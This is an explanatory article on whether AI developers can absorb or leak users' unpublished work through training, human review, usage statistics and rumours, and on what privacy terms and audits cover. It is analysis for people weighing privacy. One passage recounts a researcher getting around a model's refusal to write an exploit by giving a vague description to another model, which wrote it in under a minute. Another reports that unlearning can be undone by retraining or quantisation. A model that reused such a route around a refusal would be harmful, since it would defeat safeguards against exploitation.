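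So a model can change a good deal while a test for stored text finds nothing. The zero result shows that the model had not learned any single sequence well enough to count, and the measure ignores sequences that a model has partly learned. A failed word-for-word search for lemma 4 would be even less conclusive, because a method has no fixed wording to search for.

### One conversation among billions

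Worried users are usually told that one conversation makes a negligible difference, and the arithmetic supports this for an average conversation. A model with 100 billion parameters could hold 360 billion bits, or 45 gigabytes, if the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter still holds at that size. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its training data include trillions of words. Ten trillion words of English, at about six characters a word and one bit of information per character, contain some 60 trillion bits. That is more than 160 times what the model could hold, so nearly all of the detail must be lost.

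But a model need not forget all its training text equally. A twelve-page draft of 36,000 characters contains perhaps 36,000 bits, which by the same estimate could be stored in 10,000 parameters, one ten-millionth of the total. Storing only the draft's main trick ("multiply by a decaying weight") would take far fewer. The model therefore has room for the draft, and whether it stores it depends on whether training favours the draft over everything else.

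Training tends to push a model harder on text that the model did not predict. For each token, the slope of the error with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave that token. The slope is 0.1 for a token in a stock phrase with p = 0.9, and about ten times as large for a token in an unexpected step with p = 0.001. New expert work has more of these unexpected steps than small talk does, although typing errors are unexpected too.

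In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models regenerate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurs once. One person can easily supply ten copies by putting successive versions of a draft into the same tool over several months, and software that deletes exact duplicates may miss versions that differ by a paragraph. A developer can add more repetition by training on a small fine-tuning set several times or by generating fifty training exercises from one session.

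A model usually doesn't memorise a fact that appears only once among a great many others in its training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. A method is harder to learn than a fact, since the model has to recognise where it applies.

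The argument that one conversation is a drop in the ocean is therefore strong for a randomly chosen conversation that enters training once, but much weaker for expert text that a developer has selected, rewritten or repeated. No public evidence shows whether any of Buckmaster's, Alpöge's or Thom's sessions entered training, or which description would fit them if they did. OpenAI could narrow this down by explaining how it selects sessions for training. To measure the effect of any sessions it did use, it would have to train a second model without them and compare the two on the same problem, probably many times, which would be very expensive at this scale.

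### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit on such effects in advance. It requires some randomness in training. Let M be the training process, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities have to be almost equal. The second number, δ, allows for exceptions, and developers make it tiny. S can be any set of results, such as "all models that can prove lemma 4", so the limit covers methods as well as wording.

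Suppose each record is one session, ε = 0.1, and the finished model would have a 1% chance of finding the mathematician's proof without her session. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, adding her session can raise that chance to at most 1.105%, plus δ, an increase few people would worry about.

Now suppose she had 200 sessions, all about the same proof. The guarantee for a group of k records uses kε in place of ε, so her ε is 200 × 0.1 = 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. If the model had a one in a billion chance of finding the proof without her, the guarantee would allow that chance to rise to almost one half. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of (e^20 − 1)/(e^0.1 − 1), or roughly 4.6 billion, so a δ of one in ten billion becomes 0.46. The real effect of her sessions might still be very small, but the guarantee no longer ensures that it is.

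Developers can fix this by treating everything from one user as a single record. Then ε = 0.1 gives a user the same protection whether she had one session or 200. Her co-author would count as a second user, and the bound for the two of them together would be 0.2. When a developer says it uses differential privacy, the unit of protection therefore matters as much as the value of ε.

The standard way to get such a guarantee changes the update rule:

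θ_new = θ_old − (η/B) · [Σ clip(∇Lᵢ, C) + noise]

For each of the B records in a batch, the software computes the gradient ∇Lᵢ, which determines how that record would change the parameters, and scales it down to length C if it is longer. This limits the influence of any one record, however surprising it is. The software then adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, so that it is hard to tell whether any one record was included. To protect whole users, the software clips each user's combined contribution instead, which generally requires more noise or many more users for the same privacy level ε.

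Clipping and noise both reduce a model's quality, because they suppress rare and surprising material, which includes much of what a developer would like the model to learn. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained this way from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A twelve-page draft of about 8,000 tokens would fill eight sequences, which raises the bound on ε to 16 and means the draft could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of nearly nine million. The guarantee is therefore strong for a phone number that appears once but very weak for a whole paper.

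The VaultGemma team acknowledges that private models are still less useful than ordinary ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scores models on the share of their factual statements that are correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Google's Gemma 3 of similar size and 39.1% for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Only about 10% of VaultGemma's science answers scored 50% or more, compared with 27% for Gemma 3. Some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the data mixture of the older Gemma 2 series.

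A developer could greatly reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by using it only in fine-tuning. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the pre-training data stay exposed. That objection is weaker for users' conversations, since OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that conversations entered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during fine-tuning, which the guarantee would cover. The guarantee still wouldn't cover anything that happened outside the protected process, such as a researcher reading failed sessions and writing new tasks to fix the failures. Neither OpenAI's policy page nor Anthropic's page on personal data in training mentions differential privacy or gives an ε.

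### Deletion and unlearning

Deleting a chat does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. To undo one update, the developer would have to add back exactly what the software subtracted, which depended on the parameters at that moment and on everything else in the batch. Even then, the chat's influence could remain, because every later update was calculated from the altered parameters.

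The reliable way to remove a draft's influence is to return to a checkpoint saved before the draft entered training and repeat the rest without it. This may be affordable if the draft was added in the last round of fine-tuning, but if it was added early, the developer has to redo most of the work. The developer would also need to remove any synthetic text made from the draft and retrain any later model that learned from that text. Anthropic tells users that they can request deletion of their personal data, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about the training dataset is complex.

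Machine unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain material, using less computation than retraining. One simple method reverses the training updates on the unwanted text, raising the model's error where training had lowered it, while ordinary training on other text keeps the model from losing its other abilities. The result should be compared with a model that never trained on the unwanted text, but few people can afford to build one, so tests mostly check whether the model still gives the answers that unlearning was meant to remove.

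Models that pass such tests often still hold the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of them. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, even though nobody could have guessed those from the facts used in retraining. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rounding the parameters to four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, could undo much of the forgetting. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

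The researchers in both studies knew exactly what the models were meant to forget. To make a model unlearn lemma 4, a developer with a de-identified dataset first has to find the lemma without the author's name. The mathematician could supply the text herself, but she would have to send the company her unpublished proof again. A model that unlearns her wording might also retain the trick, and once she has published, later models can learn it from her paper.

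## How information can leak without any training

A developer can keep a draft out of every training set and still learn what is in it. A reviewer may open the chat, an analyst may see its topic in a usage report, a colleague may pass on a rumour, or an intruder may copy the file. Read literally, a promise not to train on the draft does not cover any of these cases.

### Who can open a conversation

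OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside contractors to open consumer chats for several purposes. Opting out of training rules out only one of them, improving the models. The table shows how each purpose could apply to the mathematician with the draft, and what an investigator could ask to see.

| Who might open her chat | Purpose | Does her opt-out prevent it? | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
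| Safety reviewer | Suspected abuse or a security incident | No | The flag on the chat and the case file |
| Support agent | A question she sent | No | Her support ticket |
| Engineer | A fault in the product | No | The fault report and the database query |
| Lawyer | A legal matter | No | The legal demand and the list of chats handed over |
| Contractor who rates answers | Improving the models | Yes | The list of chats shown to that contractor |

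Legal demands can cover many chats at once. The New York Times demanded 20 million chats in its lawsuit, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

The rules for business data are narrower. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI as saying that its employees can access stored API data only for engineering support, possible abuse and legal compliance. Specialised outside contractors may also have access. OpenAI tells business customers that they decide who has access within their own organisation, but that control doesn't extend to OpenAI's staff.

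Anthropic says its employees cannot open consumer conversations by default. Exceptions include chats that users agree to share as feedback and chats that designated safety staff need to review to enforce its usage policy.

OpenAI's help page mentions personnel and service providers but not AI agents. An agent that runs with a researcher's permissions can search whatever she can search, including stored conversations if she has access to them. The obvious safeguard is to give research agents credentials that do not work on the conversation store. If that safeguard failed, the agent's transcript would list the search, and the store's log should also show it.

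### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users imagined "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

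The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI mostly judge tone, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). They check whether ChatGPT answered the question and whether it was condescending, flattered the user or used too many emojis. One reviewer called the job "very rote". Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, which Tech Times UK takes to mean that other teams do. Those teams would matter more for an unpublished proof, because a person has to understand a mathematical answer to grade it properly.

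The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first. But *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. A summary such as "Works on blow-up for fluid equations, lives in Oslo" contains no name, but a specialist might still identify the person on the first guess. On its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there is little context.

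OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. The outlet also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but afterwards pointed to a help page. Its page on consumer data now states that authorised people may read content to improve its models, and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

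Other developers also use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats from users who have switched the relevant setting on, after removing account identifiers. According to Constantin, Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta contractors said that users shared private information, including their real names, with the company's chatbots (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

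None of this reporting connects Project Lily to Buckmaster, Alpöge or Thom.

### What an access log can prove

An access control decides who may open a conversation, and an access log records who did. OpenAI says that it limits access to people who need it for their work, gives them security and privacy training, and monitors and logs all access to user content. A useful entry might look like this invented one:

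> 14 July, 10:32. Support engineer 17 opened conversation 8f2c for 4 minutes. Reason: ticket 55120.

An investigator could check whether ticket 55120 exists, whether the mathematician sent it and whether it concerned this conversation. If the ticket was about another customer's bill, the log entry would be good evidence of a breach. If all three checks passed, the investigator would know that the engineer had a reason to open the draft, but not whether he remembered lemma 4 and mentioned it at lunch.

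Copies make the search harder. Suppose an automatic process exports two million de-identified chats to a contractor's review platform. The main log may contain one line for the whole export, and the platform's log may record only that reviewer 212 opened item 40981. A search for the mathematician's account would find neither entry. The investigator would have to search the platform for distinctive phrases from her draft and then find out who opened the matching items.

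Finding no entries in an access log is useful evidence only if nobody could read the data without being logged, for example through a backup. The log must also be kept until the dispute begins, and the people whose access it records must not be able to edit it. OpenAI does not say on its help page how long it keeps its access logs, or whether users can see the entries about their own chats.

OpenAI could still use such a log to support part of its denial. It could list every time anyone opened Buckmaster's or Alpöge's sessions between the start of their project and 5 September, give the reason for each, and let an outsider check that the list was complete. An empty list would be strong evidence that nobody opened the sessions while they were still attached to the two accounts, but it would not cover de-identified copies.

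### Usage statistics

Developers want to know what people use their models for without having staff read millions of chats. Anthropic described one system for this, Clio, in 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries by converting them into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. A model gives each group a title and description. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, then checks the remaining descriptions for private details. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work.

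This protects most users well. If 80,000 people ask for help with a cover letter, the group's title does not identify any of them. Researchers have less protection because the topic itself may be confidential.

Suppose the system hides any group with fewer than 25 accounts, and only three people in the world are trying a certain method for fluid equations. The system puts their chats in a larger group on differential equations, along with those of several hundred students, and gives it a harmless title. But the group's description could reveal the method if the model that writes it adds "including attempts to build a smooth force that causes blow-up". A threshold based on conversations instead of accounts would be weaker, since one person with 200 sessions could pass it alone.

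Subtracting one count from another can also help identify an account, even when both counts pass the threshold. If one report counts 41 accounts working on a topic, and a second report that leaves out Norway counts 40, then exactly one account is in Norway, and anyone who knows the field may know whose it is. Changes in usage can leak information too. If three accounts suddenly use ten times as much computing power and begin running proof checks all night, an observer could reasonably guess that they are close to a result. Zero data retention may not hide this, because a developer has to count tokens to bill for them.

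Differential privacy can protect the counts. The software adds random noise to each count, with an average size of 1/ε if one account can change the count by at most one. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which hides the difference between 41 and 40 but hardly affects a count of 80,000. A count of sessions needs much more noise, or a cap on how many sessions each user contributes. The noise does not protect the written descriptions, so the developer would also have to keep detailed reports away from the people who choose its research projects. To find a breach, an investigator would need the saved reports and a log of who had viewed them.

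OpenAI attributed its Navier–Stokes effort to a rumour, and nobody has produced evidence that it consulted usage statistics.

### What a rumour is worth

A rival that hears someone has solved a problem learns that it can be solved, perhaps with tools the rival also has. This is useful even without details of the method, because an AI company has many possible targets and each serious attempt is expensive.

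OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. Its agents then produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried, including roughly 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the real cost of OpenAI's internal model is unknown. At the public price, the work on the other problems would have cost about $8.5 million. If OpenAI wanted only a Navier–Stokes proof, a rumour that named that problem could have saved it most of the $8.5 million.

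The rumour also seems to have been exaggerated, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had completed a proof only for the Euler equations, which are not a prize problem. Even a false or garbled tip can be worth following if it points towards a problem that has become solvable. But OpenAI said that a jump in its new model's performance had also inspired the effort. It might well have tried these problems anyway, and the rumour may have affected only the timing.

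News that a particular approach works is more valuable. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 attempts at a problem, there are 50 plausible approaches, and only one of them works. Each attempt at the right approach has a 0.2% chance of success. If the company spreads its attempts evenly, the right approach gets 20, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9%

If it hears which approach works and makes all 1,000 attempts there, the chance becomes

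1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Identifying one of 50 equally likely approaches takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits of information, which is less than a computer usually uses to store one typed character. A colleague could reveal the approach by saying the word "forced" at a conference dinner. In practice, some approaches are more likely than others and experts can often rule out most of them, so the hint would usually convey less information.

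Madhavapeddy's argument about software flaws is a close parallel. He had proposed a fix for a path traversal bug in cohttp, a library for building web software. Such bugs let a visitor fetch files outside a site's public folder by putting "../" (go up one folder) into a web address, often in disguised form. The probes that reached his website within ten minutes don't quite show the effect of a rumour, because the proposed fix was public. His own experiment comes closer. After Claude Fable refused the task, he gave a vague description of the bug to another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote an exploit in under a minute, according to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes him saying that his agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

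Programmers and mathematicians can both check results quickly. An exploit works or fails, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof, so agents can make thousands of bad guesses without a person having to read them. But the search is much harder in mathematics. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their proof, and a vague hint about a famous conjecture normally leaves far more work to do than one about a small piece of code.

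Software maintainers traditionally keep a flaw secret until they have released a fix. Willison reports that Madhavapeddy thinks this no longer works when the slightest hint is enough to reveal the flaw. Madhavapeddy considered private copies of a project, continuous releases and temporary filters run by hosting companies, and tl;dr sec says that he found problems with all three. Mathematicians have fewer options. They can tell fewer people, or they can publish sooner and give rivals the partial result. Even asking a rival what it is working on reveals some information. Buckmaster emailed OpenAI without naming any equations, but still confirmed that results were coming.

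Privacy settings do not cover gossip between colleagues. But a developer could bar employees who learn about customers' work from proposing research targets, much as banks separate staff who hold clients' secrets from their traders. In a dispute, the most useful records would be the messages in which staff first proposed the project and the date of the first prompt. These could show whether the idea came from a conference, a usage report or a customer's chat.

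### Intruders and insiders

Data-use commitments do not stop intruders, who act without the developer's permission. The usual safeguards are encryption, strict limits on what each account can access, and keeping ordinary office software separate from the systems that hold conversations.

Suppose an intruder steals an employee's login and uses it to read a developer's internal messages and customer list. If the developer keeps conversations on separate systems that this login cannot open, the intruder cannot use it to read the mathematician's draft.

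The messages could still contain hints, such as a remark that a customer is close to a breakthrough. To find out what an intruder took, investigators would compare login records with records of the data that left each system, but both can be incomplete.

An insider is harder to detect because the access is often legitimate. If a safety reviewer opens a flagged chat about virology and then passes the idea to a friend on a research team, her log entry still looks normal. A developer can require a second person to approve access to sensitive chats, and can plant decoy conversations that nobody has a reason to open. These measures catch people who go looking for secrets, but not someone who comes across one while doing their job. The only record of that leak may be a private message on a phone the company does not control.

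## What developers' written promises cover and leave out

If the mathematician has a confidentiality clause, a support engineer who repeats lemma 4 in conversation breaches it. With a personal ChatGPT account, the mathematician has only OpenAI's published terms and policies, which mostly concern training and personal data. Developers offer the same models under several sets of terms, so any dispute has to start by establishing which set applied.

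In a Stanford study of six developers' privacy policies, King and colleagues used each company's published documents to answer a list of questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. They found that some companies kept chats indefinitely and some gave users no way to opt out of training. This method can show only what companies have told their users, so a developer with a clear policy would do well even if its engineers were careless about following it.

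### Terms in force in late 2026

According to Zaruko's *The AI Privacy Comparison Every Business Needs to See*, Google, xAI, Perplexity and Microsoft, like OpenAI and Anthropic, train by default on data from personal accounts but not from business ones. Meta has no separate business chatbot, so its users can't get stricter terms by switching accounts, though they can run its Llama models on their own machines.

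The details of these promises vary more. The table draws on help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic, on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and on the enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, now runs xAI's chatbot, Grok.

| Account | Training by default | How to change it | Storage | Who may read chats | Exceptions when training is off |
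|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT | On | App setting or privacy request | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors | Feedback, some security work |
| OpenAI API | Off | Customer opts in | Logs for up to 30 days, some files until deleted | Staff and contractors, for support, abuse and legal reasons | Data the customer agrees to share |
| Personal Claude | On unless the user declines | Privacy setting | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Reviewers, for shared and flagged chats | Feedback, flagged chats |
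| Claude API | Off | Customer gives permission | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged | For the strongest models, a few approved reviewers | Feedback |
| Personal Gemini | On | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to 3 years if reviewed | Reviewers, for a subset of chats and for safety | Feedback, anonymised data |
| Grok for business | Off | Customer's settings | 30 days after the session | SpaceXSI may monitor use for compliance | Feedback, de-identified data |

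The rules for personal Grok accounts have been harder to work out. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes a privacy policy that lets xAI use people's ratings of answers to improve its service. The reviewers decided that this did not directly explain the role of usage data in training.

### Grants, universities and free accounts

OpenAI treats ChatGPT Plus and Pro as personal plans, even when a researcher pays for them from a grant. ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, has training off by default. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) likewise excludes Claude for Education from the consumer rules, and Google (2026) has separate terms for education customers. Buckmaster paid OpenAI from research funds, but that doesn't show which terms applied to his drafts.

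Free accounts can come with business terms. In a notice published with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offers verified lead researchers its Team plan, with free standard seats for their groups for up to a year. The plan falls under Anthropic's commercial terms, so by default the company does not train on their content.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI*, a guide to its coding agent, Google told users it might train on their code if they signed in with a personal account or an unpaid API key, but not if they used a paid key. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, even free use of AI Studio counts as paid if the account has access to a project with active billing. The 2024 version also applied the paid terms to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so a free user in Dresden had more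 protection than one in New York.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) warns that administrators of a business account may be able to open its members' content. With an institutional account, a rival who administers the department's systems might therefore be able to read a researcher's unpublished drafts.

### The usual exceptions

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes an exception to its training opt-out for feedback, so rating an answer can release a whole draft for training. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including uploaded files, and may keep them for three years. Organisations can reduce this risk on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, where owners can disable the rating buttons for all members.

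OpenAI makes another exception for sessions in its Daybreak security programme, where it may use content from a personal account to improve its models even if the user has opted out. It says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. But a security researcher would want to keep her description of an unpatched flaw out of training.

De-identified data is the category that OpenAI could not rule out in its Navier–Stokes statement, and it could still include lemma 4. OpenAI may use such data for research and to improve its services, and Google warns that Gemini's settings do not control Google's use of chats to create anonymised data. Under SpaceXSI's stricter business terms, its de-identified data may not contain or reveal anything the customer entered. Read literally, these terms exclude the lemma in any wording and leave SpaceXSI with little more than usage counts.

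OpenAI also promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. Its policy makes no explicit exception for users who want to know whether their own sessions are in a training set.

Legal holds are another exception. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, says the 2025 court order to retain chats covered personal accounts, ordinary API traffic and ChatGPT Team, a business plan, but not Enterprise, Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but a month later the company said it would still store some data from April to September of that year.

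Users may not realize that Anthropic's training permission covers old chats they resume, so adding one line to a conversation from last year can make it eligible for training.

The developer's promises don't cover text sent to connected tools. OpenAI warns that when text goes to another company's service, such as when the mathematician's agent sends lemma 4 to an outside search service or proof checker, that company's retention rules apply. Under SpaceXSI's terms, the outside company's terms take priority if the two conflict over its service.

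### Complaints about the opt-out

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of the forum Hacker News complained that ChatGPT's training setting had switched itself back on. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected their reports. One user had noted when they turned it off, and another found it on again after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company took great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports.

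A software fault triggered by updates or changes of subscription plan would fit this pattern at least as well as a deliberate policy, and some users may have misremembered. Users can't settle the question with a screenshot because it shows the setting at only one moment, while training depends on what OpenAI's servers had recorded when its software selected the chat. OpenAI could answer most of these complaints by giving each user a dated history of the setting, including what caused each change. Thom, who says he opted out on 29 June, could use his to check the date.

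Users can opt out in the app or through OpenAI's privacy portal. The developer Edoardo Contente complained that having two controls made it seem that one was not enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false", and the company's documentation confirms that either is enough. But voice mode, like Codex, has a separate control.

### Anthropic's change of default

Terms can also change while a project is under way. In August 2025 Anthropic replaced its opt-in rule for training on consumer chats with an opt-out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks such terms. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Everyone did have to choose, but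 "opt-out" is also accurate because the policy now permits training unless the user declines.

Anthropic also broadened its exception for flagged chats. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* let the company use these chats to detect misuse and enforce its rules, including by training models for its trust and safety team. The later wording, which ConductAtlas quotes, also allows their use to "advance AI safety research", even after a user opts out.

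The basic choice for consumers has not changed since then. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) lists changes up to July 2026, mostly about connected apps, identity checks and participants in its studies. The September revision mainly restructured the disclosures for South Korea, according to ConductAtlas. Business customers faced a bigger change in 2026.

### Zero data retention

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its strongest models took effect on 9 June 2026, although the company had zero-data-retention agreements with several business customers, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that some attacks are visible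 only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards. That reason is sensible, but the rule made customers with zero-data-retention agreements choose between the privacy they had negotiated and the best models.

In September Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on two of the affected models while it prepared a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* calls the offer temporary and lets the company modify or withdraw it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, said the company was designing its safety monitoring so that it could keep offering zero data retention. But OpenAI's developer documentation allows it to stop offering zero data retention on a model to a particular customer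 after written notice. If the reason is a severe risk, staff may then read content that classifiers flag.

Zero data retention depends on the feature as well as the model. OpenAI's ordinary chat requests qualify, but uploaded files, saved conversations, fine-tuning jobs and batches (large sets of requests processed together) do not. A laboratory with zero data retention on its account could still have drafts in OpenAI's file store until somebody deletes them. An investigator would need the date, the model, the feature and the project's settings at the time to determine whether zero data retention covered a particular prompt.

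### What a negotiated contract can add

Large customers can bargain over these points. SpaceXSI's published terms are a useful starting draft because they combine a broad promise with words that weaken it. The company promises not to use customers' content to train AI systems or to develop new products, services or features. The part about development would cover an engineer who reads a customer's plans and builds on them without training an AI system. But the whole promise is "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". SpaceXSI might argue that a notice on its website was a disclosure, and one of the customer's junior employees might control the settings. A careful customer would replace those words with a rule that only a signed amendment can change the promise.

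A limit on purpose lists what the developer may do with the content and excludes everything else. SpaceXSI's list covers running the service, preventing abuse, and safety or compliance work. OpenAI's consumer policy also includes research. The policy gives developing new features as an example, so the drafters probably didn't have theorem proving in mind, but opting out of training does not remove research from the list. Customers should also check whether their contract lets the developer anonymise their data, because Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* that it may do so for research if the contract permits.

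Audit rights are harder to get. Wu points out in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that a large customer may receive administrative logs and outside audit reports but still cannot run a query inside the developer's systems. Anthropic says it records every human access to stored data from its strongest models in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and some organisations can get their own access logs. Such logs would help show whether people had accessed the data directly. To check for training use, the contract would have to name other records, such as the sources of each training set, and let an independent examiner search them. SpaceXSI's acceptable use rules require both sides to share relevant logs, but only when the customer is suspected of breaking those rules.

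Notice clauses usually cover security breaches. If a developer's own software put a customer's file into a training set by mistake, its lawyers might decide that this was not a security breach. The clause should therefore list training use and human access among the events that the developer must report, and set a deadline in days.

A liability cap limits what a customer can recover, even if it proves its whole case. Terms.Law (2026), in an automated assessment, puts the usual maximum under Google's general consumer terms at $200. Business contracts often set the cap at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a biotech company that had paid $200,000 in that period and lost the secrecy of a drug candidate worth $40 million would recover at most 0.5% of its loss. Customers with enough bargaining power ask for a higher cap, or no cap, for breaches of confidentiality.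 The remedies in a contract also matter. If SpaceXSI's service does not perform as documented, the company will try to correct the fault or let the customer cancel with a partial refund, but neither remedy would restore the secrecy of a leaked formula.

### What a customer could prove after a breach

Suppose a drug company sends an AI developer 400 molecular structures under a contract that forbids training on them. Ten months later, the developer's own laboratory announces a compound that closely resembles one of them. Some developers now work in their customers' fields. Anthropic, for example, has announced a life sciences research group with its own laboratory.

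The drug company can prove the first steps from its own files. It has the signed contract, a record of its settings and a log showing that structure 212 left its network on 3 March. It may also be able to show that the developer took more than it needed. In one test of Grok Build, a coding agent, the software uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary. Outsiders can measure an upload because it has to leave the user's machine. But Axios reported that it was still unknown whether anyone had accessed the uploaded data, or how customers could verify that Grok Build's developer had deleted it.

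The drug company would have the same difficulty. Without the developer's records, it cannot show that anyone opened the file or added it to a training set. The resemblance to structure 212 is some evidence, but its strength depends on what chemists had already published, since separate laboratories often arrive at similar compounds. Deletion records would help only a little. OpenAI records each erasure request so that it can verify compliance, but that record would not show whether the software had deleted every copy.

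Zero data retention leaves even less evidence. SpaceXSI requires customers to accept that it cannot produce deleted content, even under a subpoena. If the company kept its promise, an investigator would find nothing. Proof that it broke the promise would be a retained copy, which its ordinary records might not list. Customers with this arrangement should keep their own dated copies of everything they send.

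### A narrow promise and a broad one

A developer could offer the mathematician this sentence:

> We will not use your content to train our models unless you opt in.

Or she could ask for this:

> We will use your material only to answer your requests. "Your material" means what you enter, what our systems reply, and anything made from either, including summaries, de-identified data, synthetic data and statistics about its subject. We will not train, test or select any model with it. No person or AI agent that chooses or carries out our research will receive it. If a court order or a safety investigation requires an exception, we will tell you within five days unless the law forbids it. We will keep records of access to your material and of our training data's sources for three years, and an examiner we both accept may inspect them.

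| Event | Narrow promise | Broad promise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes a model on her draft | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A model turns the draft into training exercises | Unclear | Forbidden |
| The developer uses the draft to choose between checkpoints | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| A researcher at the developer reads the draft | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Usage statistics on her topic guide a research plan | Allowed | Forbidden |
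| A safety reviewer reads a flagged chat | Allowed | Allowed, with notice |
| Her co-author pastes the draft into another account | Depends on that account | Depends on that account |
| A connected tool keeps a copy | Not covered | Not covered |
| An intruder steals the draft | Not covered | Not covered |
| A colleague spreads a rumour about the result | Not covered | Not covered |
| The developer finds the same proof independently | Allowed | Allowed |

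The broad version would be expensive to honour. The developer would have to keep safety reviewers apart from researchers and trace the origin of everything in its training sets, including text written by its own models. It would also have to keep records about the draft without keeping the draft itself, for example by logging a code for each conversation instead of its text. A developer is unlikely to do all this for a personal subscription, though a bank or a drug company might persuade it to. Such a customer might be tempted to give up the final sentence, on records and inspection, for a lower price. That would leave it with a much stronger promise than the narrow version but no better way to check whether the developer had kept it.

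## What certifications and outside audits check

Few customers have the bargaining power to send their own examiner into OpenAI or Anthropic. Most rely on auditors the developer hires to produce one report or certificate for all its business customers. These auditors see internal records and catch many ordinary failures, such as a former employee's login that still works. They are much less likely to notice if a training set includes conversations from users who opted out.

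### What a SOC 2 auditor tests

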